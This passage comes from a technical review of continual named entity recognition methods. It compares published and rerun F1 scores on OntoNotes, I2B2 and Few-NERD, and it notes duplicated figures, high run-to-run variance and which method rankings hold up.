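| Joint training, FSE's design | 90.07 | 0 | 66.83 | 0 |

On OntoNotes, the best methods score less than a point below joint training, so this version of the test can no longer separate them. On Few-NERD, the gap is about three points. Even there, forgetting is the smaller problem, because FSE is 36 points short of a perfect score and joint training would recover only three of them.

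The second table gives macro-F1 on the greedy split, averaged over all steps. The results are Zhang and colleagues' reruns from the SPT paper, except those for IS3, which are the published ones. IS3, from Qiu's group, scales down the old types' scores inside the loss.

| Method | OntoNotes, one type per step | OntoNotes, eight types then two per step | I2B2, one type per step | I2B2, eight types then two per step |
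|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 10.64 | 20.53 | 14.49 | 24.51 |
| PODNet | 9.40 | 31.01 | 18.83 | 31.80 |
| Self-training | 32.11 | 55.06 | 20.11 | 38.06 |
| ExtendNER | 33.38 | 55.21 | 23.11 | 38.88 |
| LUCIR | 30.21 | 59.90 | 41.95 | 49.59 |
| CFNER | 41.75 | 61.06 | 37.79 | 51.61 |
| CPFD | 54.20 | 66.42 | 49.09 | 63.25 |
| IS3 | 54.65 | 66.01 | 56.87 | 63.03 |
| SPT | 58.02 | 67.78 | 62.32 | 70.13 |

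Neither Zheng's group nor Zhang's reports a joint-training score for this test, so it is unclear how much of the remaining loss in F1 is due to forgetting. A rough substitute is the BERT tagger that Zhan's group trained on all 18 OntoNotes types at once, which had a micro-F1 of 89.16. SPT's average micro-F1 is 69.09 with one type per step and 86.53 in the schedule that starts with eight types. Forgetting still seems to lower F1 a lot in the long schedule and little in the short one, though the tagger's score comes from a different experiment and is not an average over steps.

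### Scores that change between papers

When Zhang's group reran the public code, most methods in the second table scored within a few points of their published figures, but LUCIR, which ties the new model's features to the old model's, did not. Its micro-F1 on I2B2, with one type per step, was 43.86 in Zheng's paper and 63.47 in the rerun. CFNER's rose from 62.73 to 64.79, so its lead over LUCIR shrank from 19 points to about one. In macro-F1 the order reversed, with LUCIR ahead 41.95 to 37.79. LUCIR's macro-F1 rose on nine of the ten schedules, which suggests that the original runs understated its performance.

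Zheng's paper also reports identical scores for LUCIR on I2B2 and OntoNotes when the model learns two types per step, 64.32 in micro-F1 and 43.53 in macro-F1. PODNet's scores for the two datasets also match. This is almost certainly a copying error, since the SPT paper's reruns gave LUCIR a macro-F1 of 48.42 on I2B2 and 54.49 on OntoNotes. The duplicated scores also appear in the results Zheng and colleagues published with their code, and the SPT paper reprints them beside its reruns.

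Some methods' scores vary so much from run to run that their averages are unreliable. Self-training, which trains on the old model's predictions as fixed labels, averaged a micro-F1 of 39.75 over five runs in the I2B2 rerun, with a standard deviation of 17.50. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 18 to 61. LUCIR had a standard deviation of 18.25 on OntoNotes. Such large variation suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not, which would again fit too high a learning rate.

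The SPT paper reports two conflicting macro-F1 scores for SPT on I2B2 with one type per step, 62.32 and 53.07, and the difference also affects a ranking. SPT would beat CPFD with either score, but it would beat IS3, which scores 56.87, only with the higher one. The corresponding micro-F1 scores, 77.81 and 75.95, are much closer.

On Few-NERD, Learn-and-Review finishes at 57.02 in the FSE paper, below AddNER's 59.32, and at 60.32 in the GenCNER paper, above it. The two papers' scores for Learn-and-Review already differ after step 1, at 64.06 and 68.13 respectively. There is nothing to review yet, so Learn-and-Review should match ExtendNER, which scored 64.06. The higher figure therefore probably reflects a stronger starting model.

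Papers tend to reuse old baseline figures. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested their type-balanced method with CFNER's datasets, greedy split, schedules and set of competing methods, to make the comparison fair. This makes the new score comparable with the old ones, but it also carries over any weakness in the training settings.

### Rankings that survive

In the reruns, SPT beat CPFD, CPFD beat CFNER, and CFNER beat ExtendNER on all ten schedules, so the order does not depend on one dataset or schedule. An independent rerun would still be useful because SPT and CPFD come from the same group. CFNER's lead over LUCIR is much less secure, since it is under a point on two of the ten schedules.

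With the random split, the span detectors and GenCNER beat every word tagger on both datasets. The ranking of the top four is unreliable because it changes with the dataset and, for FSE and SKD-NER, with the scoring rule. AddNER's lead over ExtendNER is clear in the harder tests but not on the random OntoNotes split.

The two tables can't be combined into one ranking, because only ExtendNER and plain fine-tuning appear in both. The GenCNER paper leaves out CFNER and CPFD because they sample the data differently, and the SPT paper includes no span detector as a baseline. It is therefore unclear whether SPT forgets less than SpanKL, although each has beaten ExtendNER by a wide margin.
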